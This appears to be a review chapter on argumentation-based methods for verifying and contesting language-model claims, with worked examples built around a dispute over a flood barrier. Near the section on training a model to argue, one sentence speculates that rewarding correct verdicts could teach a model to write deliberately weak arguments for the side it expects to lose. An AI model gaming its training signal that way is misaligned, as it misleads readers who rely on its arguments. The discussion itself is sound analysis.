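After a GroundWork user adds an objection, the user or a language model still has to judge how it affects the conclusion. Argumentative language models, or ArgLLMs, use a fixed formula for this step. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each one a starting strength between 0 and 1. The formula then computes the claim's final strength, and the claim counts as true if the result is above 0.5. A reader who disagrees can change a strength or add an argument, and the formula recomputes the result. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues at Imperial College London introduced the method in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024).

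### From a claim to a graph

The system asks the model for one short argument that supports the claim and one that attacks it. The model may decline if it finds no convincing argument. In a separate request, the model rates each argument from 0 to 100 per cent, considering both whether the argument is true and how well it supports or attacks the claim. The system can stop at this point, which is depth 1. At depth 2, it also asks for a supporter and an attacker of each argument, which makes seven items including the claim.

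The result is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework. This is an argument graph with two opposite kinds of link (hence "bipolar") and a number for each item (hence "quantitative"). Its formal definition has four parts:

```
A     the arguments, including the claim
R−    the attacks: pairs (a, b) in which a attacks b
R+    the supports: pairs (a, b) in which a supports b
τ     the base score: a starting strength from 0 to 1 for each argument
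```

No pair can belong to both R− and R+. ArgLLMs also require the graph to be a tree, in which each argument has exactly one path to the claim and there are no loops. The formula can therefore be applied to the outermost arguments first, then inwards towards the claim.

The claim needs a starting strength too. One version of the method sets it to 0.5, so the verdict depends only on the arguments. Another starts from the model's stated confidence that the claim is true.

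### The DF-QuAD formula

Freedman and colleagues compute the final strengths with DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate), the rule that Cunningham and colleagues applied to parliamentary debates. For any number of supporters or attackers, their combined strength is:

```
1 − (1 − v1) × (1 − v2) × ... × (1 − vn), or 0 if there are none
```

The starting strength v0 rises by (1 − v0) × d if support exceeds attack by d, and falls by v0 × d if attack exceeds support by d.

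Suppose a reader asks for a verdict on the flood agency's claim, and the model produces this graph:

| Item | Role | Starting strength |
|---|---|---|
| The barrier cut flood losses by 40 per cent | Claim | 0.5 |
| Losses below the barrier were 40 per cent lower in the two years after it opened | Supports the claim | 0.8 |
| Both years were dry, so losses would have been low anyway | Attacks the claim | 0.6 |

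Nothing supports or attacks the two arguments, so they keep their starting strengths. The claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.60, and the verdict is "true".

The reader knows about the insurer's upstream comparison and adds it as an attack on the supporting argument, with a strength of 0.5. The formula gives:

```
supporting argument    0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5          =  0.40
claim                  0.5 − 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4)  =  0.40
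```

The verdict changes to "false", and the reader can follow exactly why. But the insurer disputes only the agency's inference, which is a weaker claim than "false", and a system with two possible verdicts cannot express the difference.

### What an edit is guaranteed to do

Freedman and colleagues define two properties that a formula should have so that people can contest its results. Both depend on whether an argument counts for or against the claim overall. An argument is "pro" if its path to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The insurer's comparison has one attack on its path, so it is a con argument. If the agency replied by attacking the comparison, the reply would have two attacks on its path and be a pro argument.

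- **Base score contestability:** raising the starting strength of a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising that of a con argument never raises it.
- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

DF-QuAD has both properties. By contrast, a user who types the insurer's objection into a chatbot cannot know whether the model will withdraw the claim, repeat it or defend it more firmly.

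The properties do not ensure that an edit has any effect, however. If the agency's evidence already has an attacker of strength 1, the combined attack stays at 1 whatever else the reader adds, and further objections change nothing. Another formula, quadratic energy, has strict versions of both properties, under which an edit does move the result. It adds up the strengths instead of multiplying:

```
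E       =  sum of supporters' strengths − sum of attackers' strengths
h(x)    =  x² / (1 + x²) if x is positive, otherwise 0
result  =  v0 + (1 − v0) × h(E) − v0 × h(−E)
```

With quadratic energy, the barrier claim starts at 0.519. The insurer's comparison lowers the supporting argument from 0.8 to 0.64 and the claim to 0.501, so the verdict is still "true". With the same graph and edit, both formulas move the claim in the right direction, but only DF-QuAD changes the verdict. Freedman and colleagues found the two formulas about equally accurate, so accuracy gives little reason to choose one over the other. They did not test or tune the threshold of 0.5.

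The properties also do not make the new result more likely to be true. In one of the researchers' examples, the model Mixtral wrongly rejected a claim because it gave a fallacious attack a strength of 0.9. Lowering this to 0.5 produced the correct verdict. The same change would have reversed the verdict even if the attack had been sound and the user mistaken. Similarly, a reader who made up the upstream figures would get the same 0.40 as one who took them from the insurer.

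### Accuracy on three sets of claims

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims adapted from existing question sets. Half the claims were true and half were false. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. They used seven models, all released in 2024 or earlier, and added the larger GPT-4o for MedClaim only.

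They compared ArgLLMs with three simpler methods: asking the model whether the claim is true, asking how confident it is, and chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. These are some of the results, with ArgLLMs at depth 1:

| Claims | Model | Direct question | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | ArgLLM, model rates the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
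| TruthfulClaim | Mixtral | 77% | 76% | 72% | 81% |
| TruthfulClaim | GPT-4o mini | 78% | 79% | 74% | 81% |
| StrategyClaim | Mixtral | 68% | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| StrategyClaim | GPT-4o mini | 77% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| MedClaim | Mixtral | 60% | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| MedClaim | GPT-4o mini | 74% | 72% | 62% | 71% |
| MedClaim | GPT-4o | 85% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

The researchers conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain of thought, which is a fair conclusion for the version where the model also rates the claim. When the claim starts with a score of 0.5 and only the arguments affect the verdict, ArgLLMs at depth 1 do worse than asking the model directly in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset.

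Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's own rating of the claim. Asking for that rating alone, as a confidence score, gives accuracy within four percentage points of the full method in every case. For the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, one of the paper's examples, the supporting argument had a strength of 0.85, the attacking argument had a strength of 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75. With a neutral starting score, the claim would have reached only 0.575, so the model must have initially rated it at about 0.7.

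If most of the final strength comes from one unexplained rating of the claim, the graph explains only the remainder. This weakens one of the main advantages claimed for the method. Freedman and colleagues call the graph a faithful explanation because the verdict follows from its contents by a known formula, whereas a chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The neutral version is better for contesting a verdict, despite its lower accuracy, because every part of the result comes from an argument that a reader can attack.

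### ArgRAG: arguments from retrieved documents

The arguments in an ArgLLM come from what the model learned in training, so a reader cannot trace them to a source. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) builds the graph from documents instead. A search tool finds the five or ten passages closest to the claim. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the system drops the irrelevant ones. The model then labels which of the remaining passages support or contradict each other. The claim and the passages all start at 0.5, and the system computes the result using quadratic energy. If no passage is relevant, the system asks the model about the claim directly.

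Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on two collections. PubHealth contains claims about public health, which they checked against Wikipedia. RAGuard contains claims by US presidential candidates, with Reddit discussions as the evidence, many of them misleading. These are the results with ten passages per claim:

| Method | PubHealth, GPT-4o mini | PubHealth, GPT-4.1 mini | RAGuard, GPT-4o mini | RAGuard, GPT-4.1 mini |
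|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, no documents | 84.0% | 83.8% | 77.1% | 72.5% |
| Model reads the passages and answers | 72.2% | 67.0% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| ArgRAG | 85.5% | 89.8% | 81.3% | 80.4% |

Giving the models documents in the usual way made them less accurate than giving them none, presumably because some passages were irrelevant or contradictory. ArgRAG avoided this loss. Part of its advantage may come from discarding irrelevant passages and falling back on the model alone, but the links between passages also helped, especially on RAGuard.

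A user can dispute a passage's strength or its label. In the paper's example, a claim has two supporting passages and one opposing passage. A user who thinks one supporting study is poor and the opposing study is good changes the studies' strengths to 0.1 and 0.9. The claim's strength falls to 0.46, and the system rejects the claim.

Starting every passage at 0.5 keeps the model's ratings out of the calculation, but it also lets repetition count as evidence. Suppose the search finds the insurer's statement and five news articles that repeat the agency's 40 per cent figure. Ignoring any links between the passages, E = 5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, so h(E) = 0.8 and the claim reaches 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.90, even though all five articles rely on one report. If the model also marked the articles as supporting each other, the score would rise further.

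Zhu and colleagues tried using the search tool's relevance scores as starting strengths, but got worse results than when they set every starting strength to 0.5. They also note that one passage may contain several arguments, even contradictory ones. For example, a paragraph from the agency's report that states both the 40 per cent fall and the two dry years would enter the graph as a single supporting item.

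### Correcting one answer or all later ones

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) turned the method into a public web application. A user types in a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and sees its graph. Each argument has a slider for its starting strength and buttons for adding a supporter or an attacker. Users can also upload PDFs for the model to draw on, or write an objection in the chat, which the system places in the graph. They can choose between DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and a third formula.

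The application generates at most two layers of arguments, to avoid overwhelming people, with up to four supporters and four attackers for each item. A claim could still have 72 arguments, 8 in the first layer and 64 in the second. The application works only with OpenAI's models and for one user at a time, so the agency and the insurer could not use it to argue with each other. Dejl and colleagues present it as a prototype and do not report a test with users.

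An edit in ArgLLM-App or ArgRAG changes the answer to only one question. If someone later asks about a different barrier, the model may make the same mistake about dry years, and a reader has to correct it again. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, call this local contestability. Their system, ArgEval, aims for global contestability, in which a correction to one case also improves results for others.

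ArgEval writes its arguments before it sees any case. The researchers tested it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour:

1. A language model reads four clinical guidelines and lists the possible treatments. The researchers kept nine of them.
2. For each treatment, the model builds a general graph of arguments for and against it, rates them, and attaches conditions. One argument against surgery, for example, applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient needs a great deal of care.
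3. For each patient, the model extracts facts such as age and tumour location from a short description. A program removes the arguments whose conditions are not met, and DF-QuAD computes a score for each treatment.

The test used 360 invented patients, covering every combination of age, tumour location, general fitness, one genetic marker and sex. An oncologist helped write and review an algorithm that labelled each treatment as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2 per cent of the labels, compared with 86.3 per cent for the same model asked directly. It also needed far less computing, because the model did not have to reason about the guidelines again for each patient. But the 16 versions ranged from 44.3 to 88.2 per cent, probably because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient it applies to.

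Dejl and colleagues then corrected a middling version of ArgEval using the case of one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. ArgEval had ranked surgery and a high dose of radiotherapy above a more suitable drug. They adjusted the strengths of the arguments about radiotherapy. They also clarified the descriptions of two facts about surgery, because the model had not classified a tumour in the thalamus as unsuitable for surgery. Across all 360 patients, the share of matching labels rose from 80.1 to 87.8 per cent.

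This is impressive for two small corrections, but the test conditions were favourable to them. A third of the invented patients had tumours in the thalamus, so the correction to surgery was relevant to 120 of them. The scoring was also lenient near the middle, because scores from 0.5 to 1 matched "recommended" and scores from 0 to 0.5 matched "not recommended". Moving the radiotherapy score to just under 0.5 was therefore enough to count as a match. ArgEval's ranking of the treatments also improved on a separate measure, from 0.965 to 0.978, which suggests that the gain did not come only from scores crossing 0.5.

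A flood authority could use the same approach to assess barriers. The insurer's objection could become a general argument against crediting a barrier whenever losses fell as much upstream, so nobody would have to think of it again for the next barrier. But a wrong correction would spread just as widely, and readers of later reports might not know about it, so it matters more who may accept corrections.

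### Training a model to argue

All of these systems use language models without further training. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) instead trains models to write and rate arguments. It also adds a third verdict, "uncertain", for claims with a final strength between one third and two thirds. The barrier claim would be "uncertain" both before the insurer's objection, at 0.60, and after it, at 0.40. That verdict is closer to what the insurer is arguing.

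The rating model learns from claims with known answers. For each claim, DF-QuAD combines the model's ratings into a final strength, which is compared with the correct value: 1 for true, 0.5 for uncertain and 0 for false. Because the formula is differentiable, the training algorithm can calculate how each rating contributed to the error and adjust the model accordingly, so nobody has to decide how strong each argument should be. The model that writes the arguments learns by trial and error, with a higher reward the closer the final strength is to the correct range.

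The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested it on two collections of claims. TFU has 750, divided equally among the three verdicts. AVeriTeC has 1,746 real-world claims. On AVeriTeC, they averaged the accuracy across the three verdicts, so guessing would score about 33 per cent.

| Method | TFU | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question, untrained | 63.5% | 45.4% |
| Direct question, best trained version for each collection | 65.9% | 48.5% |
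| Arguments, all starting at 0.5 | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Arguments, untrained ratings | 58.5% | 40.6% |
| Arguments, trained ratings, best version for each collection | 67.7% | 47.1% |
| Trained arguments, untrained ratings | 59.1% | 42.6% |

Training the ratings made the method as accurate as asking the model directly, whereas training the arguments helped only slightly. Accuracy on AVeriTeC is still below 50 per cent, which is too low for a reader to rely on. The system retrieves no evidence, and a larger model would probably do better.

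Models that reached better verdicts did not always rate arguments better. Freedman and colleagues also tested whether the models ranked arguments of decreasing quality in the right order, where 1 is a perfect score. The untrained model scored 0.88. The version that did best on TFU scored only 0.71, and another trained only on verdicts scored 0.53. Training on ranked examples as well raised the scores above 0.9, but those models scored no higher than 59 per cent on TFU. A rating can therefore help produce the right verdict without being a fair measure of the argument, which is a problem if readers treat it as one. Rewarding a model for correct verdicts could also teach it to write weak arguments for the side it expects to lose, though the study did not test this.

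### Ratings from the model being checked

In an ArgLLM, the same model writes the arguments and rates them. If it wrongly treats the barrier as effective, it may rate the agency's evidence too highly, and the formula will turn that bias into a precise-looking score. The ratings also depend on the prompt used to get them. In a trial with Mixtral on 200 claims, Freedman and colleagues changed only the prompt for ratings. With each claim given a starting score of 0.5, accuracy varied from 56 to 71 per cent.

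The wording of an argument also affects its rating. When the untrained Qwen3-8B rated several paraphrases of the same argument, its ratings had an average variance of 0.013, or a standard deviation of about 0.11. The ratings of the two arguments in the barrier example differ by only 0.2, so rewording them could occasionally change the verdict.

One possible reply is that asking a model for ratings works better than the alternatives. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with three more complex methods, which generate ten versions of an argument and measure how much they agree. Asking directly gave the most accurate verdicts in 25 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and settings, and was never significantly worse than the best method. The models were small, and each test was run only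 once. The result supports asking directly as the practical choice, but all four methods rely on the output of the model being examined, so none provides an independent check.

The method allows a different model to do the rating, and Freedman and colleagues suggest combining several models, though models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes. ArgRAG relies less on ratings by starting everything at 0.5, and ArgEval bases its ratings on documents by giving the model the guidelines. In both systems, a language model still decides which passages support or oppose the claim, and a mislabelled passage can do more harm than a slightly inaccurate rating.

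### Moving the score by assertion

Perhaps the best answer to the worry about ratings is that readers can see and change them. But this creates a problem, because a reader can move the score simply by asserting something. In the barrier example, any objection to the agency's evidence with a strength of 0.25 or more changes the verdict to "false", whether it is the insurer's comparison or the bare statement "I don't trust these figures". A reader can also lower the score by repeating an objection. If they enter the upstream comparison twice in different words, each time with a strength of 0.5, the formula combines the two into an attack of 0.75 and the claim drops from 0.40 to 0.30.

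*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) gives each link a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the strength that passes along it. An argument's starting strength then expresses how far people believe it, and the link's weight expresses how relevant it is. The insurer could therefore leave the loss figures at 0.8 and set the weight of their link to the claim at 0.

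Their algorithm, however, works backwards from a desired result. A user chooses the strength a claim should have, and the algorithm calculates how sensitive the claim is to each weight, then adjusts the weights step by step until the claim reaches that strength. A reader who wants the barrier claim to score 0.40 could get that score by halving the weight of the agency's evidence. Yin and colleagues have in mind uses such as film recommendations, where the result should follow the user's preferences, but whether a barrier reduced flood losses does not depend on anyone's preferences.

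Defenders of the method can reply that the edit is at least visible. Anyone who sees the new graph can find and dispute the halved weight or the unsupported objection, which is harder when somebody talks a chatbot into a different answer. The agency can also edit the graph, and adding an argument of strength above 0.5 against the insurer's objection would bring the verdict back to "true". But each side sets the strength of its own arguments, so the verdict may depend on who edited last.

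The method would be more useful if it showed how easily a verdict could change. For example, lowering the rating of the agency's evidence from 0.8 to 0.6 would reverse the initial verdict that the barrier claim is true. Yin and colleagues' sensitivity calculation could identify the ratings and links that matter most, so that a reader knows where to look for better evidence. None of these studies tested the systems with ordinary readers, so it is unknown whether people would use this information well.

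## Logic engines that decide what follows from a model's claims

A logic engine applies fixed rules to a set of claims and objections, so the same set always gives the same result. It can work without anyone rating how strong an objection is, whereas such ratings can affect the verdict in an argumentative language model. The engine usually still needs a language model to translate ordinary sentences into a form it can process. If the model mistranslates a sentence, or the original sentence was false, the engine can apply its rules correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion.

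### Rules and exceptions in ABDA-NL

*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) presents a public web tool for exploring disputes in plain English. A logic engine called ABDA decides which arguments stand. The language model only answers questions and translates what users type.

Each dispute is a set of facts, assumptions and rules. Strict rules have no exceptions. Defeasible rules hold normally, and each has a name so that another rule can state an exception to it. Here is the barrier dispute in that form, using ABDA-NL's "if" and "then normally":

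```
Rule 1   IF losses below the barrier were 40 per cent lower after it opened
         THEN NORMALLY the barrier cut flood losses by 40 per cent

Rule 2   IF the insurer's figures show an equal fall upstream
         THEN NORMALLY rule 1 does not apply

Rule 3   IF the insurer's figures leave out farms
         THEN NORMALLY rule 2 does not apply
```

Rule 1 is the agency's unstated warrant, and rule 2 is the insurer's objection to it. Rule 3 is the agency's new reply that the insurer counted only homes and shops upstream.

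ABDA chains the facts, assumptions and rules into arguments and works out which arguments attack which. An argument can attack another by reaching the opposite conclusion or by showing that a rule the other uses does not apply.

### Grounded labelling

ABDA labels the arguments by a method called grounded labelling, which we can carry out by hand:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers, or whose attackers are all rejected.
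2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Repeat both steps until no label changes.
4. Leave the remaining arguments undecided.

In the barrier dispute, nothing attacks the agency's point about farms, so we accept it. That point attacks the insurer's argument, so we reject the insurer's argument. This leaves the agency's main argument with no accepted attacker, so we accept it, along with the claim that the barrier cut losses by 40 per cent.

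Suppose the insurer's figures turn out to include farms, and a user switches off the assumption that they don't. Nothing attacks the insurer's argument any more, so we accept it and reject the agency's. ABDA-NL previews such changes, so the user would see before confirming that the barrier claim would change from accepted to rejected.

If the two sides merely contradict each other about the farms, the result depends on whether the user ranks one statement above the other:

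| Situation | Farms objection | Insurer's argument | Agency's argument | Barrier claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody disputes the farms objection | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| The user removes the farms objection | | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| The insurer denies it, and both statements rank equally | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| The insurer denies it, and its statement ranks higher | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

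"Rejected" means only that no argument for the claim survives. ABDA would not accept the opposite claim, that the barrier did not cut losses, because nobody has given an argument for it. "Rejected" represents the insurer's position better than an argumentative language model's verdict of "false", although readers may well take "rejected" to mean "false".

The method also cannot represent a partly successful objection. If farms make up 2 per cent of upstream losses, leaving them out hardly affects the insurer's comparison, but rule 3 still defeats it completely. The insurer would have to add a fourth rule, that rule 3 does not apply when farms are a small share of the losses. That is a reasonable request, but the engine's answer is misleading until the insurer adds the rule.

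Unsupported assertions are a problem here too. In ABDA, an exception to a rule always succeeds, however low the user ranks it. Someone could add the assumption "the agency's figures are unreliable" and a rule that makes it an exception to rule 1, and the agency's argument would fail. If the agency then denied the assumption, the claim would become undecided, unless a user ranked the denial higher than the assumption. People still have to decide which statements to include, because the engine only works out what follows from the statements and their ranking.

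### Following the result as a discussion

ABDA-NL explains each label as a discussion between a proponent and an opponent. For the barrier claim, the proponent first asserts that the agency's argument has to be the case. The opponent replies that the insurer's argument can be the case, and the proponent answers with the argument about farms. The opponent cannot attack that argument, so it concedes it, retracts the insurer's argument and concedes the agency's. The proponent can win such a discussion exactly when grounded labelling accepts the argument, so the explanation always matches the label.

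A reader can therefore look for the step where they would have replied differently. An insurer reading this discussion would see that it lost because nobody answered the point about farms, and would know what to add.

The largest dispute that comes with ABDA-NL is the American lawsuit *Popov v. Hayashi*, in which two men claimed the same baseball. It contains 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules, from which ABDA builds 77 arguments and 24 attacks. Under one rule, Popov had full control of the ball because he testified that he did. Another rule makes an exception because his testimony was inconsistent. ABDA accepts that both men have a legitimate claim to the ball and rejects the conclusion that Popov possesses it. If a user switches on an assumption about equity, the conclusion that the men should share the proceeds equally changes from absent to undecided.

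The engine computes all this in milliseconds, but the rules build on a scholar's earlier reconstruction of the case. Preparing every disputed summary this way would take a lot of work.

### What the language model does in ABDA-NL

A user can type "the insurer's numbers ignore farmland", and the model proposes a formal version of it. A program rejects proposals that are malformed or refer to unknown rules, and gives the model up to three attempts. A second model call checks for mismatches between the request and the proposal, but its comments are only advice. The user then sees the proposal as a sentence and in formal notation, and nothing changes until they apply it.

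These checks catch errors of form much better than errors of meaning. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge that two runs may formalise the same request differently. One proposal might reuse the existing statement about farms, while another creates a new statement that no rule uses. Both are well formed, but the new statement would not affect the insurer's argument. An attentive user would notice that no label changed, but might attribute this to a weak objection instead of a faulty translation.

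The model also answers questions about a dispute from its reference documents and ABDA's labels. Before showing an answer, the server checks that every quotation appears word for word in the passages it gave the model. If a draft fails, the model tries once more, and if that fails too, the user sees only a short notice. This rules out invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can still mislead by leaving out the sentence after it.

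ABDA does not use the documents themselves in its reasoning. If the agency's report mentions the two dry years but nobody has written a rule about them, it accepts the barrier claim as if every year were alike. The model might mention the dry years when a user asks about the report, and the user could then add the missing rule.

Bowers and colleagues offer users a model only if it passes every case in a set of tests on every repeat. That standard is demanding, but the tests use the tool's built-in disputes, so they do not measure how well the models translate disputes that users bring. The team also reports no study of whether the tool helps people understand or contest a conclusion.

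In ABDA-NL, a user can share a dispute through a read-only link, and recipients can save and edit a private copy. The agency and the insurer could each end up with a copy in which its own side wins. ABDA-NL also has a public collection, but a curator reviews what goes into it.

### Weighing claims by the reputation of their sources

In ABDA-NL, users rank the statements themselves. *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims* (Farrugia and Dingli, 2026), a manuscript submitted to the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*, proposes calculating the ranking from information about the sources. It describes a three-stage checker for medical claims.

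The checker first translates a claim into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about things and their relations. "Aspirin is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug" becomes NSAID(Aspirin). It then searches a database for statements that support or contradict the claim and gives each one a trust score. The score is the average of five values between 0 and 1:

- whether the source has digitally signed the statement
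- the source's reputation
- how recent the statement is
- how complete its provenance is
- how many independent sources confirm it

An administrator can give some of these more weight than others. Finally, the checker compares the most trusted statement on each side and lists the evidence behind its verdict:

```
Verified        best support is above 0.5 and leads by more than 0.3
Falsified       best opposition is above 0.5 and leads by more than 0.3
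Indeterminate   otherwise
```

The claim about aspirin is verified because its best support, a signed classification by the World Health Organization, scores 0.765 and nothing contradicts it. The claim that such drugs are safe for people with chronic kidney disease is supported by an unsigned health blog, which scores 0.244, and contradicted by the European Medicines Agency, which scores 0.739, so it is falsified.

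Only the best statement on each side counts, so nobody can win by repeating a claim, unlike in ArgRAG. The drawback is that several good studies together cannot outweigh a single source with a slightly higher score.

The barrier dispute exposes other weaknesses. The checker has no place for an objection to an inference, so someone would have to record the insurer's upstream comparison as evidence against the claim itself. Suppose the scores were as follows:

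| Evidence | Signed | Reputation | Recency | Provenance | Confirmation | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's report | 1 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| The insurer's statement | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0.48 |

The agency leads by 0.25, which is too little, so the claim is indeterminate. That seems about right. But Farrugia and Dingli also offer a stricter version for regulated fields, in which an unsigned statement scores 0. The insurer's objection is unsigned, so it would score 0 whatever its merits. The agency's report would then score 0.66 with nothing against it, and the claim would be verified.

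Reputation is also a poor guide to whether a source has a stake in a particular claim. A flood agency may deserve a reputation of 0.85 for its claims about river levels and a much lower one for its claims about the success of its own barrier, but the formula gives it the same reputation for every claim.

### How the trust-weighted checker performed

Farrugia and Dingli tested the translation stage with LogicLLaMA, a small model trained to turn sentences into logic. They compared its formulas with correct ones, giving partial credit for similar structure:

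| | General statements | Medical claims |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 254 | 50 |
| Formulas with valid syntax | 100% | 100% |
| Average similarity to the correct formula | 0.853 | 0.801 |
| Formulas fully equivalent to the correct one | 44.9% | 42.0% |

Every formula was grammatical, so a logic engine would have accepted all of them, but fewer than half were fully equivalent to the correct formula. The model did worst on claims about how drugs interact, with an average similarity of 0.479. These claims involve relations between several things, as the barrier claim does. LogicLLaMA is small and old, so current models would probably do better, but a grammatical formula could still have the wrong meaning.

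For the other two stages, the researchers built a database of 98 signed statements and checked the same 50 medical claims. The checker verified 30, falsified one and left 19 indeterminate. The database had no evidence about particular groups of patients, so the checker reached no verdict on any of the 12 conditional claims in two of the categories, which concern matters such as which patients should avoid a drug. Farrugia and Dingli regard this caution as a safety feature.

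These numbers do not measure how often the checker was right. In a signed review for the journal, Antonia Wüst points out that the researchers had no independently validated verdicts to compare with the results. She also objects to their calling the test end-to-end, because they supplied correct formulas and so skipped the translation stage. This is her most serious criticism, since mistranslation is one of the main problems the checker is meant to handle.

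The researchers also did not compare their checker with a version that trusts all sources equally, so we do not know whether the trust scores improve anything. They assigned the reputations by hand, such as 0.95 for the World Health Organization and 0.55 for Wikidata. Wüst asks how they chose these values and whether the signatures came from the named organisations or were simulated for the test. She likes the central idea, especially the explicit "indeterminate" verdict, but recommends major revisions.

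Two of her technical points matter to anyone disputing a summary. First, if a translated claim contradicts the database, the published procedure returns "indeterminate" before examining any evidence, even though the claim may simply be false. Second, a sentence with one falsified part and one indeterminate part is indeterminate as a whole. Suppose a summary includes the sentence "The barrier cost £200 million and cut losses by 40 per cent." If a reader disproves the cost, the sentence is false, but the checker would still return "indeterminate" until someone had also settled the claim about losses.

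### Checking answers against a company's policy

Trust scores are meant to handle sources that disagree about the facts. When a company's chatbot answers questions about the company's own rules, there is less to disagree about, because the company decides what the rules are. Written policies are therefore well suited to logical checking, and Amazon already offers a tool for this, called Automated Reasoning checks, through its Bedrock service.

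According to *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI agents for finance, these checks use a language model to translate a written policy into structured rules. Each rule has a formal expression in SMT-LIB, a standard format for programs that solve logical problems, and a version in ordinary language. People who know the policy but not the notation can read the ordinary-language version, but it helps them only if it matches the formal one.

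Once a policy is in this form, a solver can test whether the rules imply a statement, contradict it or leave it open. Suppose the insurer's policy reads: "Homes below the barrier get a discount if they have made no flood claim in five years." A customer who lives below the barrier made a claim three years ago, and a chatbot tells her that she will get the discount.

In logic, "if" guarantees the discount to homes without a claim but leaves other homes open. In everyday English, the sentence probably also means that other homes don't get it. The solver's verdict depends on which meaning the model chose:

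| Translation of "if" | Home with no recent claim | Home with a recent claim |
|---|---|---|
| If | Discount follows | Left open |
| If and only if | Discount follows | Discount contradicts the policy |

If the insurer tested the translation only on customers without claims, both versions would give the right answer and nobody would notice the difference. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on checking whether an AI agent's actions comply with a policy, cites a method for detecting wrong translations like this one, which leave the solver's verdict unchanged. *LEANGUARD*'s proofs hold only relative to the formal policy and to inputs that the system assumes it can trust, so the paper starts from a policy that has already been reviewed.

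The barrier claim is much harder to check this way, because no organisation has the authority to decide by policy whether the barrier cut flood losses. If someone wrote the agency's warrant into a set of rules, the solver would confirm the agency's claim, but the insurer disputes that warrant.

### Withdrawing a premise

When someone withdraws a claim, everything that depended on it needs to be rechecked. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Dong and Huang, 2026) describes a system that tracks what needs rechecking during long conversations. A language model sorts what people say into eight kinds of move, such as making an observation or proposing, supporting, undermining or abandoning an explanation. A separate program records which statements depend on which others.

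Suppose a planning meeting produces these statements:

| Statement | Rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Losses below the barrier fell by 40 per cent | |
| 2. The barrier works | Statement 1 |
| 3. A second barrier would cut losses in the next valley | Statement 2 |
| 4. The assembly can afford a second barrier | The budget |

If the agency withdraws its loss figures, the program follows the links from statement 1 to statement 2 and then to statement 3. It flags statements 2 and 3 but not statement 4. If an assistant later recommends a second barrier "because the first one works", the program can report that this advice depends on a withdrawn premise. The program finds the affected statements by a fixed rule, whereas a GroundWork user would have to ask the language model for a new judgement.

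The rule flags a conclusion when anyone withdraws any of its recorded supports, even if others remain. Suppose an engineering study also showed that the barrier works. Adding the study to the record would give statement 2 a second support, but withdrawing the loss figures would still flag the statement. A flag is therefore best treated as a reason to recheck the conclusion.

### A gain of one question in 78

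He and colleagues tried the system on 78 questions about conversations in which facts change, so that the right answer depends on the latest version. These are the results with GPT-4o:

| Method | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 69 | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o with a search of the transcript | 68 | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o with the dependency record, bare links only | 68 | 87.2% |
| GPT-4o with the dependency record, its content and a search of it | 70 | 89.7% |

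The best version answered one more question correctly than GPT-4o alone and two more than the transcript search. The researchers state that the differences are not statistically significant. The best version and the transcript search had different results on only four questions, and the dependency record was right on three of them. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 62.5 per cent of the time. The test is not good evidence that the record improves accuracy. The result also depended on how the researchers presented the record to the model.

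They also wrote a conversation in which three engineers look for the cause of a system failure, and 50 statements to check against it. The engineers first suspect that a shared database is causing login errors, then rule this out. One later statement proposes changing the login service so that it no longer depends on that database. A language model working from the transcript accepted the proposal, but the dependency record showed that the proposal relied on the abandoned explanation. The system is meant to catch this kind of mistake, but this was the only such statement the model missed. Each method got 49 of the 50 right, and a model that could search the whole transcript got all 50.

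This test provides little evidence about the value of the links between statements. When the researchers randomly deleted up to 80 per cent of them, the score stayed at 49, because the system could settle most items without following any links. The results depended on whether the record correctly marked an explanation as abandoned. When they corrupted up to 80 per cent of those marks, the share of outdated claims that the system caught fell from 100 to 27 per cent.

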